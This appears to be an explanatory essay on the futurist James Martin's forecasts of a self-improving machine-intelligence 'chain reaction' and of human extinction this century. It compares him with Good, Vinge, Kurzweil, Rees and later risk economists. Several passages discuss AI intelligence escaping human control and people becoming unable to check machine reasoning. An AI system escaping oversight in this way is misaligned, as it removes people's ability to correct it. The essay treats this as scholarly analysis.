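# James Martin on artificial intelligence, the singularity and existential risk

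## James Martin and The Meaning of the 21st Century

James Martin (1933–2013) was a British author and lecturer on computing who, late in his career, turned to the question of whether humanity would survive the twenty-first century. He expected computers to begin increasing their own intelligence in a chain reaction some decades ahead, and he thought this was the first century in which humanity could go extinct. He set out these views mainly in *The Meaning of the 21st Century: A Vital Blueprint for Ensuring Our Future* (2006), a long book for general readers. In 2005 he founded a research school at the University of Oxford, now the Oxford Martin School, with an endowment of $100 million (Newman, *Gods in the machines to usher in new age of leisure*, 2010).

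*The 17 Great Challenges of the Twenty-First Century* (Martin, 2007), an article adapted from the book, uses "the Singularity" for the process by which computer intelligence feeds on itself and grows at an accelerating rate. It uses "existential risk" for a risk that could terminate *Homo sapiens*.

### From airline reservations to human survival

Martin won a scholarship to read physics at Keble College, Oxford (Williamson, 2013, *Dr James Martin*, obituary in The Independent). After military service he joined IBM in 1959. The company sent him to New York to work on Sabre, the American Airlines reservation system, which the Valley Reporter article *James Martin* describes as the first commercial system to process business information in real time.

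Martin took up computer networks as a subject. In an interview in *The Time Is Now* (Santamaria, 2010), he recalled spending 26 December 1962 in the office of the president of IBM's international business, who questioned him all day about linking computers over telephone lines and wanted to know whether the idea would change the world or was nonsense. In 1977 Martin took a year off from IBM and wrote *The Wired Society*, which some accounts date to that year and others to 1978. In it he foresaw a planet of networked personal computers, with telecommuting, electronic commerce and cable networks serving as electronic "highways", according to *James Martin dies at 79* in the Los Angeles Times. The book earned him a Pulitzer nomination. He left IBM and lectured to executives around the world for the next 25 years. He wrote 104 books, most of them on computing, according to the Oxford Martin School's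 *Dr James Martin, 1933 - 2013* (2013).

Publishers and reviewers of Martin's later work regularly introduced him by citing the success of *The Wired Society*. That success deserves some weight when judging his forecasts, though less for artificial intelligence than for networks. In 1977 he was extrapolating from the kind of systems he had helped to build, whereas nobody had built a machine that raises its own intelligence when he forecast one.

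Martin lectured in Hong Kong on 12 September 2001, having rewritten his speech to address the attacks on the United States the day before. The first question from the audience was about an IBM operating system. According to the Los Angeles Times, he later said this made him see that he had to move from the details of technology to human survival. He died on 24 June 2013 in Bermuda, where he owned an island.

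### The book and its argument

Riverhead bought the North American rights in 2004, when the book was still subtitled "Humanity's Greatest Challenge" and a four-part television documentary was planned to accompany it (Publishers Weekly, *A guru for the 21st century*, 2004). Riverhead published its edition in August 2006, and Eden Project Books published the British edition the same year. A film narrated by Michael Douglas accompanied the book. A British paperback followed in July 2007.

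Martin also revised Chapter One for a later printing, and at least one of the changes concerns extinction. In the earlier text, Martin wrote that humanity had not run the risk of extinction "since our caveman days". *21st Century Thinking* (2016), a blog post, reproduces extracts from that version. In the revised chapter, Martin removed the reference to cavemen, so the claim covers the whole of human existence.

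Martin's reasoning in *The Meaning of the 21st Century* starts from trends. He compares some of them to freight trains because they have so much momentum that they are either inevitable or very hard to change. He counts about a hundred, including population growth, the decline of ocean fisheries and rising productivity. An estimate of future population, for example, can be used to work out the demand for food and water. He also calculates that a society growing at 2.5 per cent a year would be 12 times wealthier after a century. Together these trends form what he calls a skeleton of the future, though the details remain open.

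In Martin's view, only very large surprises can break a trend. He thought the attacks of September 2001 barely affected most trends, whereas the First World War ended Europe's Belle Époque. He considered a lethal influenza epidemic likely enough to call for precautions.

A commenter on *The canyon and the singularity* (2007), a reader's blog review of the book, made a standard complaint about this method. The commenter objected that futurologists exaggerate the fashionable beliefs of their own day, as the comics of the 1950s did when they put everyone on the Moon by 2000. Martin has a fair answer for physical trends, since an aquifer that farmers drain faster than rain refills it will run dry whatever people believe. The answer is weaker for computing. His forecast for machine intelligence depends on trends that follow Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip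 doubles at a regular interval. Martin himself calls these trends "fundamentally different" from the freight-train trends, so the case for the freight trains does not carry over to his forecast.

Martin organises the book around an image of the century as a deep river canyon with a bottleneck at its centre, and of humanity as rafters on the river. He places the bottleneck around mid-century, when the stress on the planet's resources is greatest. Population peaks then, at about 8.9 billion in the projection he used, while water tables drop and new consumers in at least 20 countries eat more meat, which takes more grain and so more water. Technology speeds up over the same decades, and Martin lists nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotic factories and "intense forms of computerized intelligence". A later commentary by Rosen, in *Identifying the Problems of the 21st Century*, gave a range of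 9 to 12 billion for the population peak. A higher peak would make the passage through the bottleneck harder but would not change Martin's basic argument.

Martin called the young people who were at school when he wrote the Transition Generation, and thought they would have to steer through the canyon. He wanted all of them to learn about the century ahead, because he did not expect the people in power to act. He thought most institutions had no long-range view. Politicians focus on the next election, executives focus on quarterly profits, and industries with large investments in oil have a strong incentive to keep things as they are.

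The Transition Generation can use "leverage factors", which Martin defines as "small and politically achievable actions that can have powerful results". His favourite example is teaching women in poor countries to read, which costs little, and women who can read tend to have fewer children. Another is the eradication of smallpox. Health workers vaccinated everyone in a ring around each outbreak, and the disease disappeared from one country after another; the last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. Leverage can also do harm. By Martin's account, the Soviet Union saw a military opportunity in a world without smallpox and secretly built a plant that could make up to 100 tons of the virus a year. The biggest leverage factor he could think of was a decision by the Chinese government to develop clean-energy products and sell them at the world's lowest cost.

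None of the chapter's examples concerns computer intelligence. This gap matters because Martin claims leverage factors only for "most" of the harmful trends, and the factors he describes work through mechanisms people already understood, such as vaccination and literacy.

Reviewers found related weaknesses. *The Meaning of the 21st Century* (2008), a review of the paperback under the book's own title, praised its breadth and optimism but found it sketchy on how anyone would carry out the recommendations, particularly as Martin was so critical of large bureaucratic governments. Publishers Weekly's review called the book a "sometimes scatterbrained romp" that Martin should arguably have split into two or three. The criticism about implementation is more serious, because if the solutions are cheap and already known, the obstacle is political, and a list of solutions does not remove it. Martin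 saw this and proposed education as the remedy, but education is slow, and by his own account the decisions have to come soon.

In the last step of his argument, Martin claims that this is a "make-or-break century". He compares technology to an avalanche that began with the Industrial Revolution and is still gathering speed. Almost every technology can be used for good or evil, and as technology grows more powerful, the gap between the best and worst outcomes widens. He reasons that humanity will reach a point where it cannot survive unless it has acted deliberately to make itself safe, and that this point will probably come this century. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of reaching the end of the century.

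Martin expects a civilization far richer than today's if people act well, with "eco-affluence", his term for high living standards that do not use more than the environment can provide. If they act badly, he fears a new Dark Age in which mass terrorism, world war, deliberate pandemics and extreme poverty feed a worldwide pattern of hatred and violence. Extinction is a separate possibility, and he writes that civilization may not survive even if the species does.

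### Where machine intelligence comes in

The book has 24 chapters in four parts. Part 1, "The need for transition", has eight, including "Too many people", "Destitute nations" and "Climate catastrophe". Part 2, "Technologies of sorcery", has four: "Genetically modified humans?", "Nanodeluge", "Automated evolution" and "The transhuman condition". Part 3, "Through the canyon", opens with "The awesome meaning of this century" and then covers corporations, culture and terrorism. Part 4, "The gateway to the future", covers the world beyond the canyon, and its second-to-last chapter is "Russian roulette with *Homo sapiens*".

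After the canyon, Martin hopes for smoother water but expects "a different type of turbulence", in which people acquire the means to transform human beings and computer intelligence races far beyond human intelligence. He adds that this raises questions about how people stay in control. The blog post *The canyon and the singularity* interprets the book in the same way. It says that humanity will return to a dark age if it fails in the canyon and meet the singularity if it gets through. It also says that Martin's own contribution was to describe the period before the singularity, and that he stopped just beyond the canyon.

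If superhuman computers arrive only after mid-century, as in this sequence, the Transition Generation can deal with water, climate and population first. Chapter One has no plan for an earlier arrival, which would bring both kinds of turbulence at once. Martin did not keep the two fully apart, however, since he expected powerful computing inside the canyon.

### Sixteen problems, seventeen challenges

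The revised Chapter One ends with a box of 16 large-scale problems. Number 13 is "Runaway computer intelligence", described in a single sentence. The 2007 article has 17 "great challenges", mostly phrased as tasks, such as "Reversing Poverty" and "Conquering Disease". The Singularity is number 12 and existential risk is number 13. The total varied between versions of Martin's material. *Bookcase*, Le Pla's review for a New Zealand management magazine, gives it as 15. The two lists that Martin published compare as follows, sorted by subject.

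| Subject | Problems in the revised Chapter One | Challenges in the 2007 article |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, food and population | 6 | 5 |
| Poverty, migration and globalism | 3 | 2 |
| War, terrorism and religious extremism | 3 | 2 |
| Disease | 1 | 1 |
| Self-improving computer intelligence | 1 | 1 |
| Human extinction | 1 | 1 |
| A new Dark Age | 1 | 0 |
| Human abilities and future civilization | 0 | 5 |
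| **Total** | **16** | **17** |

Twelve of the 16 problems therefore concern the environment, poverty or armed violence. Artificial intelligence takes up somewhat more of the 2007 article than this count suggests, because Martin returns to the Singularity under challenge 15, where he names it as one reason future changes will be more extreme than most people can understand.

Others' descriptions of the book gave computing a similarly small place. The review in Kirkus Reviews focused on water, forests, cars and nuclear power, and mentioned computing only as "electronic brain appendages". The abstract for Martin's talk at Microsoft Research, *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, lists environmental destruction, overpopulation, poverty and terrorism as the crises. It presents computers as good news, citing the prospect of linking them to the human brain.

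A problem's place on the list does not indicate how serious it is. Martin writes that some of the problems are worse than climate change, such as a world war with nuclear and biological weapons. He thinks the worst, a scientific activity that accidentally wipes out humanity, is perhaps the least probable. He also believes that most of the solutions are not technically difficult, with two exceptions that he does not name in the chapter. Runaway computer intelligence would be an obvious candidate for one of them.

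The revised Chapter One is available as a copy on a personal blog, and the 2007 article is on a technology site that was not Martin's. Rosen reproduces the list of 16 problems in the same wording as the blog, which is some evidence that the copy is faithful. Penguin's page for the paperback, *The Meaning Of The 21st Century*, has a summary and praise but no extract, and its e-book page has no extract either. The chapters "Automated evolution", "The awesome meaning of this century" and "Russian roulette with *Homo sapiens*" do not appear to be freely available online, and their titles are poor evidence of what Martin argued. The fullest free statements of his view of self-improving machines are the 2007 article and his 2010 interviews with Newman for Times Higher Education and Santamaria for the magazine Sublime.

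## The singularity as a chain reaction of machine intelligence

Martin's written account of the singularity is short. In the revised Chapter One of *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, computers gain the ability to increase their own intelligence "until a chain reaction happens" and then improve "at electronic speed". In the 2007 article, Martin added that computer intelligence would be "quite different from human intelligence", and that the process would come "decades from now". Together the two passages make a claim with five steps:

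1. Engineers build computers whose intelligence differs in kind from human intelligence.
2. These computers become able to raise their own intelligence.
3. Their intelligence feeds on itself, at the speed of electronics rather than of human thought.
4. The rate of improvement rises rapidly.
5. Other technologies also begin to evolve by themselves, and people risk losing control of the change.

Martin sees the danger in the change itself, not in a machine that sets out to harm people, though he thought technical controls would be necessary to keep machines acting in humanity's interest. He expected the singularity to make many technologies "infinite in all directions", the title of a 1988 book by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

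In these texts, Martin dated the singularity no more precisely than "decades from now", but in 2010 he told Newman that within 30 years machines would do 80 per cent of existing jobs better and more cheaply than people. He also expected computers of "unbelievable power" to transform corporations within a few decades, whether or not the singularity had happened by then. His forecasts about jobs and machine self-improvement are therefore independent.

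### Alien intelligence

Martin described machine intelligence as unlike human intelligence at least as early as *After the Internet: Alien Intelligence* (2000). According to an annotation by the reviewing service Book News, the book's thesis is that computers are developing a radically different intelligence rather than merely following human logic, and that this intelligence is more powerful than human intelligence in the areas on which it focuses.

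Martin explained the term on a radio programme, "Future Talk", whose host interviewed several writers on artificial intelligence. UFO Magazine (2002) printed extracts from the programme. Another guest, the roboticist Hans Moravec, predicted robots that could reason like humans by 2040. Martin, by contrast, said that almost everything written on the subject gave the mistaken impression that computers would be intelligent in the way humans are. He saw something completely different evolving, which people would often be unable to understand.

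His first reason was that computers no longer just followed programs. Engineers could set them up to read, learn and evolve on their own, and the results would be surprising. His second reason was that computers were, by his estimate, already millions of times faster than the human brain and might become hundreds of billions of times faster. People might then be unable to follow the logic behind what a computer told them to do.

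The point about learning is stronger than the one about speed. Speed alone would not make a mind alien, since a human mind running a million times faster would still reason like a human. But a system that finds its own methods may reach correct answers in a way that no person designed and nobody can easily reconstruct.

In a line from his 2006 book quoted by Publishers Weekly, Martin also called human intelligence "very broad but relatively shallow" and machine intelligence "very narrow" but potentially "miles deep". This description fits chess programs well but is a poor fit for large language models, which learn from human writing and can discuss almost any subject. Martin was more accurate in expecting such systems to be hard to understand, since researchers still only partly understand how large language models reach their answers.

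By 2010 Martin was calling the alien intelligence of his 2000 book by a less dramatic name, "non-human-like intelligence", or NHL. He told Santamaria that NHL would soon be able to "breed" its own software. This links the 2000 book to the chain reaction in his later work, because software that breeds better software is a simple form of self-improvement.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The chain reaction argument predates Martin. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave it its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Newman's summary of the theory Martin subscribed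 to has the same structure, in which someone builds a machine more intelligent than humans and that machine then builds one more intelligent than itself.

Martin's emphasis on narrow intelligence changes this argument. Good's machine can design computers because it is better than people at everything, whereas Martin's needs to be better only at designing computers, which makes the chain reaction easier to start. But a machine that improves in one narrow field may not get better at anything else, so Martin needs a further reason to think that its intelligence would race beyond human intelligence in general. He gives none in the 2007 article or the 2010 interviews.

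The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the name "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He asked whether anyone could guide events so that humanity survived. He described several routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" along with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He based his timescale on the steady progress of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

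Martin kept Vinge's term and his question about guiding events, but rejected the idea of a sudden break. He told Santamaria that most writers on the singularity describe a runaway intelligence that appears very suddenly and that humans have no idea how to control. "I don't really believe in this doomsday view," he said. He expected "numerous transitions" in different areas and at different times.

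This fits his belief in narrow machine intelligence, since a system that improves itself in one field need not do so in another. It fits less well with a single chain reaction at electronic speed. The two are compatible if each field has its own chain reaction, but the early ones would then give people some warning of what to expect from the later ones. In the same answer, however, Martin allowed that there might be an explosion of intelligence far beyond what humans can understand or control.

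The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone else to popularize the singularity. Danaylov (2010) writes in *James Martin's The Meaning Of The 21st Century* that Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom both appear in Martin's documentary. Kurzweil (2005) predicted that nonbiological intelligence would match human intelligence within 25 years and then far exceed it. He also predicted that tiny robots in the brain would greatly enhance human intelligence, leading to an "intimate merger" of humanity with its technology. He had told "Future Talk" that there would be no clear line between humans and machines, because a person in 2040 would be part machine.

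Martin also expected brain implants, and he described particles that would enter brain cells through the bloodstream and communicate wirelessly with electronics. Kurzweil thought machine intelligence would become part of the person, but Martin thought it would remain foreign and that people would need "a close synergy" with it. He also thought computers would get better at imitating some aspects of human intelligence, and that these human-like abilities would help people use the deeper, non-human kind.

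The difference affects who has control. If people merge with machines, they share in each increase of intelligence, and the concern is who has the technology. Kurzweil suggested on "Future Talk" that the threat came from the humans who controlled the technology. If the intelligence stays alien, people depend on results they cannot check. Martin said on the same programme that the machines' own power could be a threat, and UFO Magazine quotes him asking whether "we control the machines" or they "control us". An interpreter would help only if people could tell whether its translations were faithful, and Martin did not tell Santamaria how they could.

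Martin was also sceptical of uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer. He told Santamaria that "a lot of nonsense" surrounded the singularity and gave uploading as his example. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose, who considered it absurd, rather than making an argument of his own. The chain reaction does not require uploading, so Martin's forecast does not depend on whether Penrose was right.

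### Would the chain reaction run away?

Whether a self-improving machine improves faster and faster depends on how long each redesign takes compared with the one before. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from Martin.

Suppose a computer takes two years to design a better version of itself. Each new version might be capable enough to do the next redesign in half the time. Or the easy improvements might run out, so that each redesign takes 10 per cent longer than the last even though the designer is more intelligent.

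| Redesign | Years, if each takes half as long | Years, if each takes 10% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.66 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2.93 |
| **First five** | **3.9** | **12.2** |
| **All later ones included** | **never more than 4** | **no limit** |

If the first redesign takes *T* years and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, all of them fit within *T*/(1 − *r*) years when *r* is less than 1. With *T* = 2 and *r* = 0.5, this gives 4 years. When *r* is 1 or more, the total time grows without limit.

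The halving could not go on forever, because the twentieth redesign would take about two minutes, which is too short to manufacture a chip or run a long experiment. It could still be dangerous, since all the redesigns after the third would fall within a six-month period.

A machine that doubled its ability every two years would become enormously capable, but people would have two years between versions to test the latest one and decide whether to continue. Martin's chain reaction "at electronic speed" requires the intervals between improvements to shrink until people can no longer keep up.

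He comes closest to arguing for this pattern in Chapter One, where he compares technology to an avalanche. In the Industrial Revolution, he writes, each wave of technology brought new ideas for improvement, and the waves came faster and faster. This is a real historical precedent for shrinking intervals. However, the number of inventors and the money available to them also grew over those two and a half centuries, so better technology alone may not have caused the speed-up.

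Martin's remarks about the speed of computers give some further support. Faster machines would shorten the calculations in a redesign, but they would do less to speed up building and testing hardware, and their speed does not show that the problems stay equally hard. He also told Santamaria that the singularity was "an inevitable consequence of computer intelligence feeding on itself". Since he used "the Singularity" to mean this same process, the statement nearly repeats his definition. In the 2007 article and the 2010 interviews, he assumes, rather than argues, that the intervals shrink.

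### Talks and interviews, 2010–2013

Martin returned to the singularity several times in his last three years, and other people's accounts of what he said do not always agree. Andrew Crofts, a ghostwriter, stayed on Martin's island and wrote a book about him. In *The Change Agent*, a short article about the book, Crofts (2010) wrote of the singularity's "imminent arrival" and said it was "now upon us". Martin's own estimate was "decades from now". Crofts was promoting his book on a website devoted to the singularity, and the phrases are probably his own, not Martin's.

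Nikola Danaylov, the founder of the same website, interviewed Martin for an hour in February 2011 for the podcast Singularity 1 on 1. *We Can Control Accelerating Technology* (Danaylov, 2011) includes the recording and a list of topics, among them the singularity and the risks and promises of artificial intelligence, but no transcript. The title agrees with what Martin had told Santamaria the year before, though as a headline it may not be in Martin's words.

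Later that year Martin wrote the cover story for Oxford's alumni magazine. According to a summary by the Oxford Martin School (2011), he predicted that intelligent supercomputers would help raise education levels around the world while working hours fell. He also warned of a "bleak phase" of possible famines and natural disasters, but in the summary the cause is climate change, not computers.

In July 2012 the Oxford Martin School's *Can we survive the 21st Century?* (2012) presented a filmed conversation in which Martin and the Oxford physiologist Denis Noble discussed the role of computers in human development. Danaylov (2012), in *Voices from Oxford*, listed the singularity among the subjects, along with the complexity of the human brain and quantum entanglement. He reported that Martin was sure humanity would survive the century, and that people would choose whether the century brought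 near extinction or a new era of civilization.

Judging by their descriptions, two recordings from the first half of 2013 add little about self-improving machines. *What will the future be like?* (2013), a video the Oxford Martin School released in February, includes "genuine artificial intelligence" and small nuclear fusion plants among the technologies that Martin expected to transform the future. The abstract of Martin's lecture *The Transformation of Humankind* (2013), which Oxford put online in May, does not mention artificial intelligence. It calls for "extreme paradigm shifts" for which humanity is almost totally unprepared.

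Martin gave his last major talk at the Global Future 2045 congress in New York on 15 June 2013, nine days before he died. Its host, the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov, hoped to move people's minds into machines by 2045 and so make them immortal. Martin had dismissed this idea three years earlier, so his presence does not mean he shared Itskov's aims.

Reporters described the talk differently. Dambrot (2013), in *The world according to Itskov*, described a long survey of environmental dangers, followed by a list of trends and technologies that could have a positive effect. The list begins with "The Singularity and an emerging technocracy" and also includes artificial intelligence, driverless cars and the capture of rainwater. Dillow and Krasnove (2013), in *This is what the world will look like In 2045*, by contrast, reported Martin as saying that the technocracy would be the new aristocracy,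 because people with access to the best technology would have advantages that others lacked. If Dambrot listed this new aristocracy as a benefit, the singularity's place on the same list is weak evidence that Martin regarded it as simply good.

Dillow and Krasnove also describe a feedback loop in human intelligence, which differs from the loop in the 2007 article. Brain implants and genetic enhancement would make people smarter, and smarter people would produce better ideas and inventions, leading to an avalanche of new technology. This is close to two of Vinge's routes and to Kurzweil's merger. It would be much slower than a chain reaction among computers, since people need years to develop, approve and adopt a medical technology.

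In Robohub's *Global Future 2045 takes a hard look at today* (2013), written the week after the event, Frank Tobe, who publishes a robotics news site, reported that Martin described the road to 2045 as "supremely challenging and Darwinian". A month later, in *Paradigm Shift* (2013), Tobe recalled a long list of new technologies, each "infinite in all directions" and advancing independently of the others. He also quoted Martin's view that advanced technology makes people need still more advanced technology to survive, rather than giving them mastery over nature. On this view, giving up on powerful computers would not be safe either.

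Martin's tone became more hopeful. In the 2002 article he asks whether machines will control people, in 2007 he warns of harmful, uncontrolled change, and in 2010 he says he is excited, not scared. His underlying position changed much less. In the 2007 article he also looks forward to an advanced civilization in which machines do all the work, and in the 2010 interview he still allows for an explosion of intelligence beyond human control. His tone differed partly because Santamaria asked him directly how he felt about the singularity, whereas the article was a list of challenges.

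### The forecast in late 2026

AI systems now do some of the work that Martin's chain reaction requires. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It has found that, on largely software tasks, this length doubles within months. The length was about an hour in March 2025 and has grown much longer since. This progress makes the second step of Martin's claim far more plausible than it was in 2007. The later steps remain open, because a doubling time for task length does not show that each redesign of an AI system takes less time than the last. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) against treating AI as a potential superintelligence, and they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly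 AI has its effects. A similar limit may apply to self-improvement. If AI research depends heavily on open-ended judgement, faster coding would shorten only part of each redesign, and the slower part would limit the chain reaction.

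## Could humanity end this century? Martin, Rees and Bostrom

Martin argued that humanity could go extinct this century because of the growing power of technology as a whole. He treated self-improving machines as one danger among several, so his case does not depend on them.

### The thousand-year argument

In Chapter One of *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, Martin asks readers who find the danger far-fetched to imagine technology accelerating for another thousand years. He thought technology would probably keep gaining power for centuries, and that only an extreme catastrophe would stop it. After a thousand years, it would be "far too dangerous to live with". He uses this to support his claim that humanity will need deliberate action to survive, probably in this century. He adds that if humanity gets through the century, it will have acquired the wisdom to survive long term.

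The thousand-year picture supports the need for action better than it supports the date, because nothing in it puts the critical point in the first of the ten centuries. For the date, Martin relies on dangers he thought were close, such as engineered pathogens and cheap weapons of mass destruction.

Martin's picture also needs a reason why growing power would favour destruction, since technology improves defences as well as weapons. He does not give one, but he could have added that defences have to work every time to prevent extinction.

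Martin also writes that this is the first century in which *Homo sapiens* could be terminated. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the start about half a century earlier. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he dates the first man-made risk of this kind to the first atomic bomb test, when some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a risk because nobody could be sure at the time. The American and Soviet nuclear arsenals then created a much greater risk.

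Martin writes that the combination of risks makes the probability of not surviving the century "relatively high", though he does not claim that any single danger is likely to end the species. He gives certain scientific experiments, for example, a low probability of doing so. Small risks can add up to a large one. If, hypothetically, humanity faced 20 independent risks this century, each with a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction, the chance of escaping all of them would be 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent, leaving a 46 per cent chance of extinction.

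The result depends heavily on the starting figures. With 20 risks of 0.1 per cent each, the total is only about 2 per cent. It also depends on whether the risks are independent. If all 20 disasters would follow from the same world war, the total could be as low as 3 per cent. Martin gives no probability for any individual risk, so his conclusion is possible but unproven.

### Surviving more than one century

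The table shows humanity's chances of surviving ten centuries in a row under three invented patterns of risk, each starting at 50 per cent.

| Risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 1 century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in every century | 50% | 0.1% | almost none |
| 50% at first, halving each century | 50% | 29% | 29% |
| 50% this century, 1% in each later one | 50% | 46% | 18% |

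If the risk stays at its current level, humanity almost certainly dies out within the thousand years. If it halves each century, the later risks soon become negligible, and the chance of survival levels off at about 29 per cent. A single drop to a low level helps for a while, but even a constant risk of 1 per cent per century keeps reducing the chance of survival. Martin's long-term hope therefore requires the risk to keep falling.

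The importance he gives to this century depends on the same fall in risk. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers an action that cuts this century's 20 per cent risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk stays at 20 per cent in every later century, the action is worth only a tenth of a century of human life, because a later disaster will probably soon destroy whatever it saved. If the risk lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent, the action is worth about 16 centuries by his formula. If the high risk lasts 50 centuries, the action is again worth about a tenth of a century.

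Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend but who will have a long and happy life if they survive it. That person should put great effort into surviving the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left. Martin's idea of a "make-or-break century" holds only if humanity is in the first person's position.

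Philosophers use "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, for the hypothesis that risk is high now but will fall if humanity survives. Martin's version is unusually strong because he expects risk to fall within a single century. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* supports the hypothesis with a quotation from Carl Shulman, who expected risk to approach zero "within a few centuries". If the risk of extinction were 50 per cent in each of three centuries, humanity would have a one in eight chance of surviving all three.

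### Does survival bring wisdom?

Martin compares humanity to a teenager learning to drive in a Lamborghini. If people can cope with the Lamborghini, he writes, they will probably cope with future centuries. But the analogy only works if the car stays the same, and Martin's accelerating technology would give humanity a faster one every year. Thorstad makes a more general version of this objection. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology is so destructive, and since future technology will be more powerful, the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise.

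Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord answered, much as Martin did, that humanity would grow wiser. Thorstad finds this answer "thin on details". He asks what wisdom means here, why it should increase dramatically and how it would reduce the risk by enough. Greater unity among nations would help by making leaders care about everybody's survival, but China and India each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so their leaders would have less than seven times as many people to care about. Thorstad thinks even a twentyfold increase would fall far short of what pessimists need. More patient government would help too, but he doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

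In his 2007 article, Martin warns of a gap between skill and wisdom, because science and technology are accelerating "furiously" and wisdom is not. He adds that society's best brains are too busy with immediate problems to reflect on long-term consequences. He wanted people to close the gap, but humanity could survive the century without doing so.

On a more charitable reading of Martin, humanity can survive only by acting deliberately, so any survivors must have some of the wisdom they need. But this conflicts with odds of fifty-fifty, which leave plenty of room for luck. The Cold War is a discouraging precedent because humanity survived it, yet Martin's list of the century's large problems still includes a nuclear and biological war that could end civilization.

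In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) offer a better reason to expect the danger to fall. They concede that supporters of the time of perils hypothesis had mostly asserted it without a strong defence, but they argue that safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more for safety.

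In their model, the risk of catastrophe at any time is proportional to

*A*^α × *x*^β, where β is greater than both α and 1, and α is greater than 0.

Here *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. Society lowers *x* by banning risky processes or spending on protection. If *x* stays fixed, better technology always raises the risk, as Martin feared. But society can lower *x* and still become richer. Suppose α is 1, β is 2 and technology improves fourfold. If society then gives up 60 per cent of what it could consume, risk falls by 36 per cent and consumption rises by 60 per cent. Under suitable conditions, the risk rises at first and then falls towards zero quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving indefinitely.

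This would give Martin the mechanism he lacks. It fits both his forecast that society could be 12 times wealthier after a century and his belief that halting technology is not the answer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if technology stopped for good at a level where some risk remained, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

The argument assumes, however, that governments weigh safety against consumption sensibly. Thorstad, criticizing an earlier version of the model, objected that safety is a global public good, which each country would prefer others to pay for, and that elections favour short-term results. He also objected that the model treated consumption, rather than technology, as the source of risk. The 2024 model deals with this last objection but only partly with the others. Martin thought that politicians looked no further than the next election, so he could not easily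 have relied on a model that assumes good policy.

He would also have disagreed with the economists about speed, because he thought rapid change was itself dangerous. According to the abstract of a later version of their paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk "may easily be high". In a separate model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner do consider risk that comes from the rate of development. In that model, faster growth has an ambiguous effect on long-term risk if there is no policy response.

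*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers another reply to Thorstad that applies more directly to artificial intelligence. It distinguishes lasting dangers from those that humanity passes through once. Nuclear war can happen in any century in which the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond that of humans) may be a single transition, and a benign superintelligence might even protect people from other threats. The post's subjective estimate is a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. This argument is the most promising defence of Martin's claim that whoever survives this century will last, but it works only if the singularity is a single event, and Martin expected "numerous transitions", each of which might be dangerous.

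### Rees's fifty-fifty odds

The only estimate Martin gives of the risk of human extinction comes from the astronomer Martin Rees. In *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, Martin reports that Rees rates the odds of *Homo sapiens* surviving the century as "no better than fifty-fifty". His source is Rees's book *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*.

Rees's sentence was about civilisation rather than humanity. *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Tickell's (2003) review of the book, quotes him as giving those odds for "our present civilisation on earth". Rees likewise wrote in Times Higher Education that 21st-century technology might threaten "our civilisation". Thorstad also takes the figure as a 50 per cent chance that civilization will collapse.

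Martin's mistake is understandable, because the British edition had the subtitle "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". Tickell thought the publishers had chosen it to frighten readers. The announcement of Martin's talk at Microsoft Research, also called *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, applied the odds to humanity too. Rees did not always correct this reading. In the Future of Life Institute's *Martin Rees on the Prospects for Humanity* (2018), an interviewer from the institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, attributed to him a 50/50 chance of "some sort of existential risk". He replied that he was a technical optimist and a political pessimist.

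Distinguishing collapse from extinction changes the odds considerably. Suppose that civilization has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing this century and that one collapse in ten leads to extinction, while the rest leave survivors who might rebuild. The risk of extinction is then 5 per cent. If it stayed at that level in every century, humanity would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries, compared with 0.1 per cent at Martin's odds. Martin recognizes the distinction elsewhere in the chapter, and in the sentence before the odds he quotes Rees on "an irreversible setback" to civilization.

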